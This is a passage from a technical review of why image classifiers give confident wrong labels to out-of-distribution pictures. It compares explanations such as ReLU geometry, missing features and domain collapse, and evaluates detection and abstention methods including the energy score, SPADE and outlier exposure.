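People can also be convinced by an explanation for a label that turns out to be wrong. A direct test is to remove the feature that seems to explain the label and check whether the label goes away. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, did this with photographs of objects that happen to look like faces, such as electrical outlets. They asked models that take pictures and text to choose between four kinds of face ("human", "animal", "cartoon" and "alien") and "other". People had judged all the faces in this comparison to be non-human. The table shows how often two of the models answered "human" on 400 photographs.

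| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| The part that looks like a face | 59.0% | 51.2% |
| The same part cut into tiles and shuffled | 25.0% | 59.0% |
| A piece of background from the same photograph | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| A plain patch of the average colour | 0.0% | 100.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL gave similar answers for the faces, and anyone who saw an outlet labelled "human" would probably attribute the label to the holes that look like two eyes and a mouth. That explanation is at least partly right for LLaVA-1.5, which gave the answer less often as the face disappeared, but it is wrong for Qwen2-VL, which answered "human" for every blank patch even though "other" was available. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of the patches, it described a person each time.

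The wording of the options also mattered. When Chen and colleagues gave only the five category names, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 11% of the faces and 17% of the backgrounds, so its preference for the face disappeared. Zhou and Firestone's method has no comparable control, and high agreement between people and the network would not prove that they responded to the same thing.

Some current models can partly distinguish look-alikes from real things if the answer options include both. For *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025) collected about 500 pictures of real things in 16 categories and 700 of look-alikes, including toys, drawings and chance resemblances. CLIP matched each picture to the closer of two texts, such as "a photo of a real dog" and "an image of an object that looks like a dog". With the best pair of texts, it was right 81%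 of the time, compared with about 58% for always answering "look-alike".

The researchers then measured the average difference between CLIP's features for look-alikes and for real things, leaving out the category under test. Shifting the features of the two texts along that difference raised the accuracy to as much as 94%. This is a best case, since they report the size of shift that worked best for each pair of texts. But it suggests that CLIP's features contain much of the distinction, which CLIP cannot express when it can only choose from a list of bare class names.

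### What is out-of-distribution for a person?

Comparing people with classifiers on unfamiliar pictures raises a further difficulty. A classifier's training pictures form a definite collection, but nobody has a record of everything a person has seen. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore define unfamiliarity for people by how far a distortion lowers their accuracy. They first convert each accuracy $a$ to $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values near 100%. The score is then

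$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are the average converted accuracies on distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on the undistorted ones. Suppose people get 90% of clear pictures right and 75% of blurred ones, which convert to 2.2 and 1.1. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the blur scores about −3.7. A loss of contrast with the same score is equally hard for people, even though the pictures look quite different.

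Xu and colleagues applied the score to existing data on people who sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. The conditions fell into four groups, from almost undistorted to so distorted that people did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues call the two middle groups near and far OOD. These names refer to how hard the pictures are for people. All the pictures still show listed classes, so this is covariate shift.

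Comparing 31 models on pictures of matched difficulty changed which ones made the most human-like errors. Convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local patterns, were more human-like than vision transformers on moderately hard pictures but less human-like on very hard ones. Models trained on pictures and text together were the most consistent. Pooling all the distortions would hide the reversal between convolutional networks and transformers, and would include pictures that nobody can recognise, where agreement is meaningless.

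One of the measures behind these rankings is error consistency, which checks whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than chance would predict:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}.$$

If a person and a classifier are each right on 80% of the pictures, by chance they would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, a total of 68%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 80%, then $\kappa$ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

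In recent studies, error consistency between people and machines has been hardly any higher. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people and 58 models on six unusual distortions. The best models matched or beat the best people in accuracy, but error consistency ranged only from 0 to 0.4. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) tested whether people differ from machines because they have time to think. It showed people pictures for 8 to 267 milliseconds and required quick answers, but error consistency still never exceeded 0.4.

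Error consistency ignores which wrong label each observer chose, so a person who takes a blurred cat for a dog and a classifier that takes it for a boat count as consistent. Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong label. On moderately hard pictures, several models agreed with people in this way almost as often as people agreed with each other. Some distorted pictures seem to lead people and machines to the same wrong label, and such a label is unlikely to be preposterous.

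On average, though, people's errors resembled other people's more than any model's. Xu and colleagues treat agreement between people as the ceiling for a fair comparison, and the same check would make sense for objects missing from the list. If people who had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog split evenly between the two, we could not count a classifier's choice of "dog" as different from theirs, but we could count its 97% confidence as different.

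## Why are classifiers confident about inputs unlike their training data?

Softmax forces a classifier to choose one of its classes even when the picture shows something else, but it does not explain why that class gets a much higher probability than the others. Researchers have traced this confidence to the geometry of common networks, to what training rewards, and to how networks respond when familiar features are missing. These explanations are compatible, but they apply to different kinds of pictures.

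### Logits that keep growing along a straight line

Most image networks have used the ReLU function or a close relative of it. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks become almost completely confident about inputs far enough from the training data, in almost any direction.

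Treat a picture as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, so that a black picture is the origin. Multiplying all the pixel values by a number $\alpha$ moves the point along a ray, a straight line that starts at the origin. The proof then has four steps:

1. Each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so the logits are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The space of inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.
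2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. A ray can cross only finitely many regions, and beyond some distance it stays in a single one.
3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ holds the region's weights for the class and $a_k$ is a constant.
4. The gap between the top class and any other grows in proportion to $\alpha$, unless the two have exactly the same slope along the ray. Softmax turns a growing gap into a confidence that approaches one.

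For almost any input $x$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is an $\alpha > 0$ such that the network gives some class a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ on the scaled input $\alpha x$. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

Suppose that a network has two classes and that the gap between their logits grows by 0.3 per unit of distance, starting from zero.

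| Distance | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 57.4% |
| 10 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 20 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 30 | 9 | 99.99% |

A higher logit for the other class at the origin only increases the distance at which the classifier becomes confident. If that class leads by 2 at the origin, the predicted class is still ahead by 7 at 30 units, and the confidence is 99.9%. With no lead at the origin, dividing all the logits by ten, a stronger version of a common adjustment, means that the input has to be ten times as far away to reach the same confidence.

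The theorem concerns only the gap between the two logits, so both could be low, and a detector that uses the largest logit might then flag the input.

This behaviour is not inevitable for every classifier. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which every training picture contributes to the logits and its contribution shrinks rapidly with distance:

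$$z_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}.$$

Far from all the training pictures $x_l$, every contribution is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the confidence approaches its minimum of $1/K$. For example, if there are two classes, $\gamma$ is 1, and the absolute differences between the two classes' coefficients add up to 10, their bound gives a confidence of at most 51% when the nearest training picture is at least 2.5 units away. They call it an important open problem to get a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks.

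### Why photographs are a different case

Hein and colleagues write that their theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem relies on multiplying an input by a large number, but pixel values are limited to a fixed range. If that range runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the brightest value in a photograph is 0.8, multiplying the photograph by more than 1.25 takes it out of the range. A photograph of an aeroplane lies within the same limited range of pixel values as the photographs of dogs, so it is not "far away" in the sense of the theorem.

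Researchers looked for the smallest multiplier that, applied to random noise, made a network 99.9% confident. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of four networks. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a digit classifier, 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 9.9 for a CIFAR-100 classifier and 28.1 for a classifier of street numbers. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid pictures because their values were out of range. When the researchers moved the values back into the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the pictures still received more than 95% confidence.

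This shows that valid pictures can produce extreme confidence, but the theorem doesn't explain it, because moving values back into the range sets everything above 1 to 1, and the picture no longer lies on the ray. If the original noise was spread evenly between 0 and 1, a multiplier of 8.1 would make about 88% of the values fully bright, leaving a mostly white picture with dark and coloured specks.

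The geometric explanation, based on distance from the origin, fits confidence on unscaled pictures poorly. The digit classifier was most confident on handwritten letters, which look most like digits, averaging 82%. It averaged 65% on clothing, 49% on everyday objects in grey and 46% on smoothed noise. The CIFAR-10 classifier, by contrast, averaged 83% on smoothed noise, 80% on street numbers and 76% on the everyday objects of CIFAR-100. Explaining confidence on photographs requires considering what the network extracts from them.

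### Features that separate the classes and little else

Li and colleagues argue that training a classifier to tell cats from dogs does not push it to learn what makes an aeroplane different from both. The training loss falls when the network separates cats from dogs, and a feature that detects wings would not help with that because neither animal has wings.

Here is an invented illustration. Suppose the network has four features that respond to parts of a dog, such as a long snout, and each adds 2 to the dog logit and −1.5 to the cat logit when fully active. A clear photograph of a dog activates all four, which gives logits of 8 and −6. The nose of an aeroplane activates only the snout feature, and the logits are 2 and −1.5. The gap of 3.5 is enough for 97% dog. The wings, the engines and the runway add nothing to either score, so they cannot reduce the confidence. (Features in real networks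 seldom have such clear meanings.)

To test whether networks lack the features they would need, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard network, on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It correctly classified 95% of pictures from these classes. When they then gave it pictures of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, presumably because the features that distinguish cats from vehicles also apply to dogs.

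They measured the overlap with the Mahalanobis distance, a common way to detect unusual features. If $\phi$ is the list of features for a picture, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, then the squared distance is

$$D_c^2 = (\phi - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi - \mu_c).$$

The method uses the distance to the nearest class as its out-of-distribution (OOD) score. When the features are independent, the formula divides each difference by the feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. On the dogs, the method had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

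"Cat" is a reasonable label for a dog, so this experiment shows that features can be missing without producing a preposterous answer. A result on striped textures is closer to an example of a preposterous answer. Li and colleagues found that, for networks trained on ImageNet-1K, logit-based scores were no better than chance at separating pictures of stripes from ImageNet pictures. A stripe pattern usually contains no object, although some stripes may look enough like a zebra, an ImageNet class, to make that label understandable.

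### Is the information missing or just hard to find?

A poor detection score can mean that a network's features don't distinguish out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures from in-distribution (ID) ones, or that the detector uses informative features badly. To separate these possibilities for four ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on each network's features. It learned to tell ID from OOD pictures using examples of both, and was tested on other pictures from the same two sources. A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so the oracle indicates how much information the features contain about the difference, not how well a real detector would perform.

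On difficult collections such as ImageNet-OOD, which consists of unlisted objects, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, because their oracle is linear and a more flexible classifier might find differences it misses. The result does show that part of the problem lies in the features and not in the choice of score.

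The other part comes from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues pooled the features of ID and OOD pictures and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features varied most. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best detection. The AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average.

A simplified example shows why dropping directions can help. Suppose the OOD pictures differ from a class by three standard deviations in one direction and look ordinary in all others. The difference adds $3^2 = 9$ to the squared distance. For normally distributed features, the squared distance of an ID picture averages $n$ over $n$ directions, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n}$, so the added 9 is easier to detect when $n$ is small.

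| Directions used | Average for ID pictures | Standard deviation | Average for OOD pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 32 | 32 | 8 | 41 |
| 768 | 768 | 39 | 777 |

With one direction the new pictures stand out clearly. With 768, the 9 units disappear in the ordinary variation.

Nobody can choose the right directions without knowing which out-of-distribution inputs the classifier will receive. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the 32 directions that helped one vision transformer detect ImageNet-OOD images made it worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals in iNaturalist.

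### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the picture

Detectors based on logits also conflate two kinds of uncertainty, according to Li and colleagues. Label uncertainty is doubt about which listed class is correct, and OOD uncertainty is doubt about whether the picture belongs to the training distribution. These detectors use softmax confidence, which measures label uncertainty, as a substitute for a measure of OOD uncertainty.

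Label uncertainty can be high when OOD uncertainty is low, and the reverse. A photograph of a cat next to a dog has high label uncertainty because both labels are right, but low OOD uncertainty because it is an ordinary picture for a cat-dog classifier. The aeroplane classified with 97% confidence has low label uncertainty, although it should have the highest OOD uncertainty.

Li and colleagues found both cases in ImageNet networks. The AUROC for separating in-distribution pictures that have several correct labels from ImageNet-OOD pictures was only about 0.6. They also tested 14 networks with four scores based on the logits. At thresholds that accepted 95% of in-distribution pictures, the networks accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution pictures on average.

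Not all of these accepted pictures received a confident answer. When many ID pictures are ambiguous, the threshold has to be low to let 95% of ID pictures through, and an unlisted object can then pass with a hesitant label. The detector can therefore fail even where the classifier responds sensibly to unlisted objects. The 60% measures the detector's failures, and only an unknown fraction of those are preposterous answers.

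### Detecting what is absent

If networks lack features for new things, it is puzzling that logit-based detectors flag objects outside the training classes as well as they do. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that these detectors succeed mainly because familiar features are absent from the image, not because the network responds to anything new in it.

In the invented example above, a real dog activates four dog features and the aeroplane activates one. The largest logit falls from 8 for the dog to 2 for the aeroplane, which is evidence that most of a dog is missing. But the confidence only falls from almost exactly 100% to 97%, because softmax compares the classes with each other, and one dog feature with no cat features still strongly favours "dog" over "cat".

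Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes, tested it on all ten, and counted the features with an activation above 1. Pictures of known classes had about ten such features, compared with about six for pictures of new classes.

They then checked whether the missing activity depended on the objects or the backgrounds. They trained a network on eight classes, including aeroplanes, dogs and trains, and left out seven others, such as cats and cars, to use as new classes. For each picture of a known object, they made a copy in which they strongly blurred the object but not its surroundings. They call a feature a presence feature if its activity fell in the copy, since it must depend at least partly on the object. If its activity rose, they call it an absence feature.

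They used these categories to break down how far a new object's top logit fell below the average for the class the network assigned it. The result for the picture with the lowest top logit was:

| Type of feature | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|
| Presence features that support the class | 6.232 |
| Absence features that count against it | 1.114 |
| Presence features that count against it | 0.130 |
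| Absence features that support it | 0.050 |

About 83% of this total came from lower activity in features that normally support the class. Across all 857 pictures of new objects, such features accounted for nearly all of the variation in the top logit. They were even more active than usual for the new objects that the network scored as most familiar. The network therefore gives a low logit to a new object that lacks these features, which allows the object to be detected, but it gives a high logit and makes a confident mistake when the object happens to have them.

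Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions of the hypothesis. The first was that the largest logit would detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis distance. The logit is computed with weights for the features that matter to each class, while the distance uses one set of weights for all classes. The table gives the AUROC.

| Known and new classes | Largest logit | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
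|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 new | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 new | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNet-1K and 1,000 easier new classes | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet-1K and 1,000 harder new classes | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The second prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look new. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540. The third was that training on extra classes would give the network more informative features. Adding 80 other CIFAR-100 classes to a ten-class network's training data raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score used only the original ten logits.

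All three predictions were correct, but other theories also make the last two. Almost any theory predicts that a blurred object is harder to recognise, and the account by Li and colleagues also implies that more classes lead to more useful features. The breakdown of the logits is more specific evidence for this hypothesis, but it comes from one network and a modest set of pictures.

The hypothesis also predicts that the detector will miss an unlisted object pictured beside a dog, because the dog activates all its usual features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest that the limitation may be hard to avoid for any system that learns from narrow experience. They cite a 1970 experiment by Blakemore and Cooper, in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines were later virtually blind to lines in the other direction.

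### Domain feature collapse

Every picture used to train a classifier of tissue samples shows tissue, so the classifier doesn't need to learn to tell tissue from anything else. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that training on pictures of a single kind, or domain, discards the information that would identify pictures from other domains. For example, they suggest that a model might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignore his color.

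Their proof relies on mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $a$ reveals about $b$. They assume that training finds features $\phi$ that keep all the information needed for the label $y$ and minimise

$$L = I(x;\phi) - \beta\, I(\phi;y),$$

where $x$ is the picture and $\beta$ sets how much the label matters compared with brevity. They divide the content of a picture into class features and domain features $x_d$, which are independent of each other. Under these assumptions, $I(x_d;\phi) = 0$, so the features retain nothing about the domain.

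Suppose there are two equally common classes and $\beta$ is 10. Features that record only the class contain one bit, so $L = 1 - 10 = -9$. Recording one more bit about the domain raises the first term to 2 but adds no information about the label, so $L = -8$. Minimizing $L$ therefore favors the features that record only the class.

The proof is less informative about a property that never varies in training, such as being a microscope image. A constant carries no information, so keeping it adds nothing in this formula, and the equation holds whether or not the network would react if the property changed. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that real training may not compress this far, and that their experiments don't measure mutual information directly.

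The experiments cover 11 narrow datasets, from butterflies to playing cards. For the colon tissue dataset, the table gives the FPR@95 (lower is better) on tissue classes left out of training and on pictures from other domains, such as digits, everyday objects and chest X-rays.

| Score | Unlisted tissue | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, same network | 40.8% | 12.5% |
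| Distance to nearest training pictures, same network | 40.0% | 13.2% |
| Distance to nearest training pictures, DINOv2 | 67.4% | 0.0% |

Softmax confidence detected street numbers and furniture almost as poorly as it detected an unfamiliar type of tissue. DINOv2, a network trained on a very broad range of pictures that did not include the tissue, separated images from the other domains perfectly but did worst on the unfamiliar tissue.

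The paper's abstract gives 53% as the result for handwritten digits alone, but in the detailed results the figure for digits is 38.2%, and 53.0% is the average over eight collections. The results for individual collections range from 3.3% for chest X-rays to 96.1% for textures. Stained tissue is itself a kind of texture, so the texture images may have contained patterns that the classifier had learned to associate with its classes.

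The two middle rows are evidence against a complete collapse. They use features from the same tissue classifier, and those features still distinguish most pictures from other domains. The features retained much of the domain information, but the softmax output did not reflect it.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

According to all of these accounts except the geometric theorem, nothing in training on a fixed set of classes teaches a network to represent what is new about inputs from outside them. Broader training should therefore help, and the results with extra CIFAR-100 classes and with DINOv2 support this. The theorem holds regardless of what the network has learned, so even a ReLU network with excellent features would become overconfident far enough along a ray.

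Explanations of this confidence differ on which score should best detect out-of-distribution inputs. The familiarity hypothesis favours the largest logit over the Mahalanobis distance, and the largest logit did do better on new classes from the same dataset as the known ones. In the single-domain tests by Yang and colleagues, the distance did better on pictures from other domains. Averaged over ten datasets, its AUROC was 0.944 for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.874 for softmax confidence and 0.876 for the energy score, which combines all the logits. The three scores were about equal on pictures from the same domain whose classes were not among the classifier's labels. Missing features may be the main clue for a new animal, while a picture from a different domain also produces unusual combinations of features, which only a distance can detect.

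The accounts also differ on which pictures should receive the most confident wrong labels. If familiar features are responsible, these pictures should mostly be near OOD. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confidently mistake new categories for very similar known ones. Many such answers are reasonable, like "dog" for a wolf. On this account, a preposterous answer requires a picture that shares a decisive feature with a class but little else, like the red stitching that AlexNet labelled "baseball". The digit classifier tested by Hein and colleagues was more confident about letters than clothes, which fits this account. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was slightly more confident about street numbers than everyday objects, which does not fit it well. How similar two pictures look to a person may be a poor guide to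 which features they share for a network.

### Can a classifier still be a useful detector?

Li and colleagues conclude that detectors built on ordinary classifiers measure whether the features are unusual or the label is uncertain, when they should measure whether the picture comes from a different distribution. These measures can still be useful if they usually give the same result. The largest logit already detects far OOD pictures fairly well for ImageNet networks, and Dietterich and Guyer expect it to keep working well even when networks have features that represent new objects properly. Li and colleagues concede that such methods sometimes achieve reasonable results and that training on many classes generally improves them, but they report that even a very large DINOv2 network left more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD that their oracle could not remove.

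Some failures attributed to detectors may come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) calls his finding complementary to the argument by Li and colleagues. He tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the supposedly new class, and measured an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. But the network had seen memos in training, and the detector's reference set of familiar documents also contained them. The detector correctly scored memos as familiar, and the test counted this as an error. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911, and the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937.

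This rescues one result but not the general approach. In 19 tests without this fault, on documents, text and other data, Balachandran found that a classifier trained with OOD examples could use the network's responses to distinguish OOD inputs from in-distribution ones, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without such examples performed as well. Li and colleagues found the same gap between their oracle and ordinary detectors.

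Another defence of OOD detectors changes their purpose. The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* objects, as its title indicates, to judging detectors by whether they recognise new kinds of object. A runtime verifier runs alongside a program and catches unreliable outputs. This task is close to failure detection, but a detector would still have to catch the aeroplane labelled "dog" with 97% confidence, so the change of purpose does not help with preposterous answers.

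*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detection method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which OOD inputs matter. The intuition is that someone could build a test from exactly the pictures a detector wrongly accepts. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that a picture comes from a different distribution, and that estimate depends on what the other distribution might be. Their objection to classifiers stands, but any alternative also has to assume something about the OOD pictures it will receive.

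## Can a classifier be made to answer reasonably or to abstain?

Rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold cannot catch mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network, to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It confidently labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so any threshold strict enough to reject those dogs would also have rejected the trucks.

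A remedy therefore has to use a different signal or change the network. When a cat-dog classifier is shown an aeroplane, the remedy can aim to make it abstain, answer "dog" with low confidence, or give either a broader label or the correct one.

### Abstaining when the logits are low

Softmax depends only on the gaps between the logits and discards their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level. The energy of a picture $x$ with logits $z_k$ is

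$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The negative energy is high for familiar pictures, and the detector abstains when it falls below a threshold. Here are two sets of logits for a classifier with three classes:

| Logits | Largest softmax probability | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 99.9% | 8.0 |
| −2, −9, −10 | 99.9% | −2.0 |

The second set is the first with 10 subtracted from every logit. The confidence stays the same, but the negative energy falls by 10. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 test picture and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

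The energy score also works better than confidence on ambiguous pictures. If a picture shows a cat next to a dog and both logits are 8, the confidence is only 50%, but the negative energy is 8.7, so a threshold on energy would accept the picture.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of in-distribution (ID) pictures. The link is indirect, because adding 10 to every logit would lower the energy without changing the training loss, which uses softmax probabilities. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis gives a more concrete explanation, that a picture without the usual features of any class produces low logits and so has high energy.

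Liu and colleagues tested the score on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six collections of out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures. The table shows the results for four of them and the average over all six. The last two columns give the FPR@95, the share of OOD pictures that pass when 95% of in-distribution pictures do.

| OOD pictures | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy | Accepted, softmax | Accepted, energy |
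|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (LSUN-Crop) | 0.957 | 0.984 | 30.8% | 8.3% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.882 | 0.899 | 59.5% | 40.1% |
| House numbers | 0.919 | 0.910 | 48.5% | 35.6% |
| Textures | 0.885 | 0.852 | 59.3% | 52.8% |
| Average of six | 0.909 | 0.919 | 51.0% | 33.0% |

The score needs no retraining and leaves the labels unchanged, so the only loss is the 5% of ID pictures that the system needlessly rejects. A third of the OOD pictures are still accepted. Fewer textures were accepted at this threshold than with softmax, but the AUROC on textures was lower, so at some stricter thresholds the energy score would accept more textures than softmax does.

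The gain is less dependable on ImageNet. Li and colleagues compared softmax confidence, the largest logit, entropy and energy on a ResNet-50. All four accepted between 77% and 82% of the unlisted objects in ImageNet-OOD, and softmax confidence accepted the fewest. On textures, softmax confidence accepted 66% and the other three between 52% and 59%. These figures include every accepted picture, whatever label it received, so they don't show how many absurd labels the energy score removes.

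### Abstaining when the features are too far from the class

A detector can also check whether a picture resembles other members of the class that the network assigned to it. Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, do this with a test called SPADE. It has four steps:

1. For every training picture, measure how far its features are from those of its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same class.
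2. For each class, keep only the largest of these distances and fit a curve to them.
3. Use the curve to set a limit for the class.
4. If a new picture is farther than this limit from its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the assigned class, abstain.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about unusually large values. Under mild conditions, the largest values of very different quantities, such as earthquake intensities and wave heights, follow the same family of curves. If $G_c$ is the curve for class $c$ and $z_c$ the new picture's distance, the system gives its label when

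$$z_c \le G_c^{-1}(1-\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is a small number that the designer chooses. Suppose that the limit for "dog" is 0.6. A wolf at a distance of 0.5 gets the label "dog", while an aeroplane at 0.9 leads to an abstention, even if its softmax confidence is 97%. Each class has its own limit because some classes vary more than others. A single limit could reject unusual members of a varied class and accept strangers to a uniform one.

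Atienza and colleagues tested SPADE with a ResNet trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC, with the plain nearest-neighbour distance for comparison.

| OOD pictures | Softmax confidence | Nearest-neighbour distance | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 0.725 | 0.628 | 0.619 |
| NINCO (near) | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 0.878 | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| Textures (far) | 0.828 | 0.961 | 0.959 |
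| OpenImage-O (far) | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.858 |

SPADE was much better than softmax on textures, about equal on OpenImage-O and worse on the other three datasets. The simpler nearest-neighbour distance beat SPADE on every dataset except iNaturalist. SPADE's main practical advantage is that it still works when the designer stores only a small sample of the training pictures. Storing only a small sample made the nearest-neighbour method considerably worse on CIFAR-100.

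A classifier that abstains on most OOD inputs can also needlessly abstain on a very large share of ID pictures. To reject 95% of the textures, SPADE would also have to reject 25% of ID pictures, compared with 59% for softmax. To reject 95% of SSB-hard, SPADE would have to reject 85% of ID pictures, compared with 74% for softmax.

The "provably" in the title refers only to a theorem about pictures that someone has deliberately altered to fool the network. SPADE counts any other picture as OOD if its features are extreme compared with the training features, so an aeroplane picture whose features resemble a dog's doesn't count as OOD and still gets the label "dog".

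Softmax did better on near OOD and distances did better on textures, so combining them seems promising. Li and colleagues added the two scores together, which improved texture detection for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

### Training the network to be unsure

Outlier exposure changes the network itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, continued training finished classifiers on two streams of pictures, the usual labelled ones and a large, varied collection of outliers that belong to none of the classes. For a labelled picture $x$ of class $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

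$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x').$$

The first term gets smaller as the network gives the correct label more probability. The second is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the $K$ classes. For a cat-dog classifier, an outlier labelled "dog" at 97% adds 1.77 to the sum before weighting, and an outlier at 50% adds 0.69. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images.

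The researchers took the outliers from collections of web images and removed pictures that also appear in the training sets. The OOD test pictures came from other sources. The table shows the results for softmax confidence, averaged over the test collections. The last two columns give the share of ID pictures that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of OOD pictures.

| Classifier | AUROC before | AUROC after | Needless rejections before | Needless rejections after |
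|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

These gains are larger than those the energy score achieved without retraining, and they extended to kinds of outlier not used in training. For example, a house-number classifier trained with photographs of ordinary scenes and objects as outliers became better at detecting emojis and street-sign letters. Variety among the training outliers seems to matter, because when they were ID pictures distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD pictures no better than before.

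Liu and colleagues adapted outlier exposure to the energy score by penalizing ID pictures whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained this way accepted 3.3% of OOD pictures, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ so that outlier exposure would have a negligible effect on accuracy. The figures from Liu and colleagues support this, with the error rate on ordinary test pictures rising from 5.16% to 5.32% for CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 24.30% for CIFAR-100.

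Li and colleagues found a much larger loss of accuracy on pictures of known classes that look different from the training data. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and another with outlier exposure. The second network was better at detecting most kinds of unlisted object, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy fell by more than 10% on pictures of CIFAR-10 classes that came from other collections or were degraded by effects such as blur. Its accuracy on ordinary ID pictures also fell.

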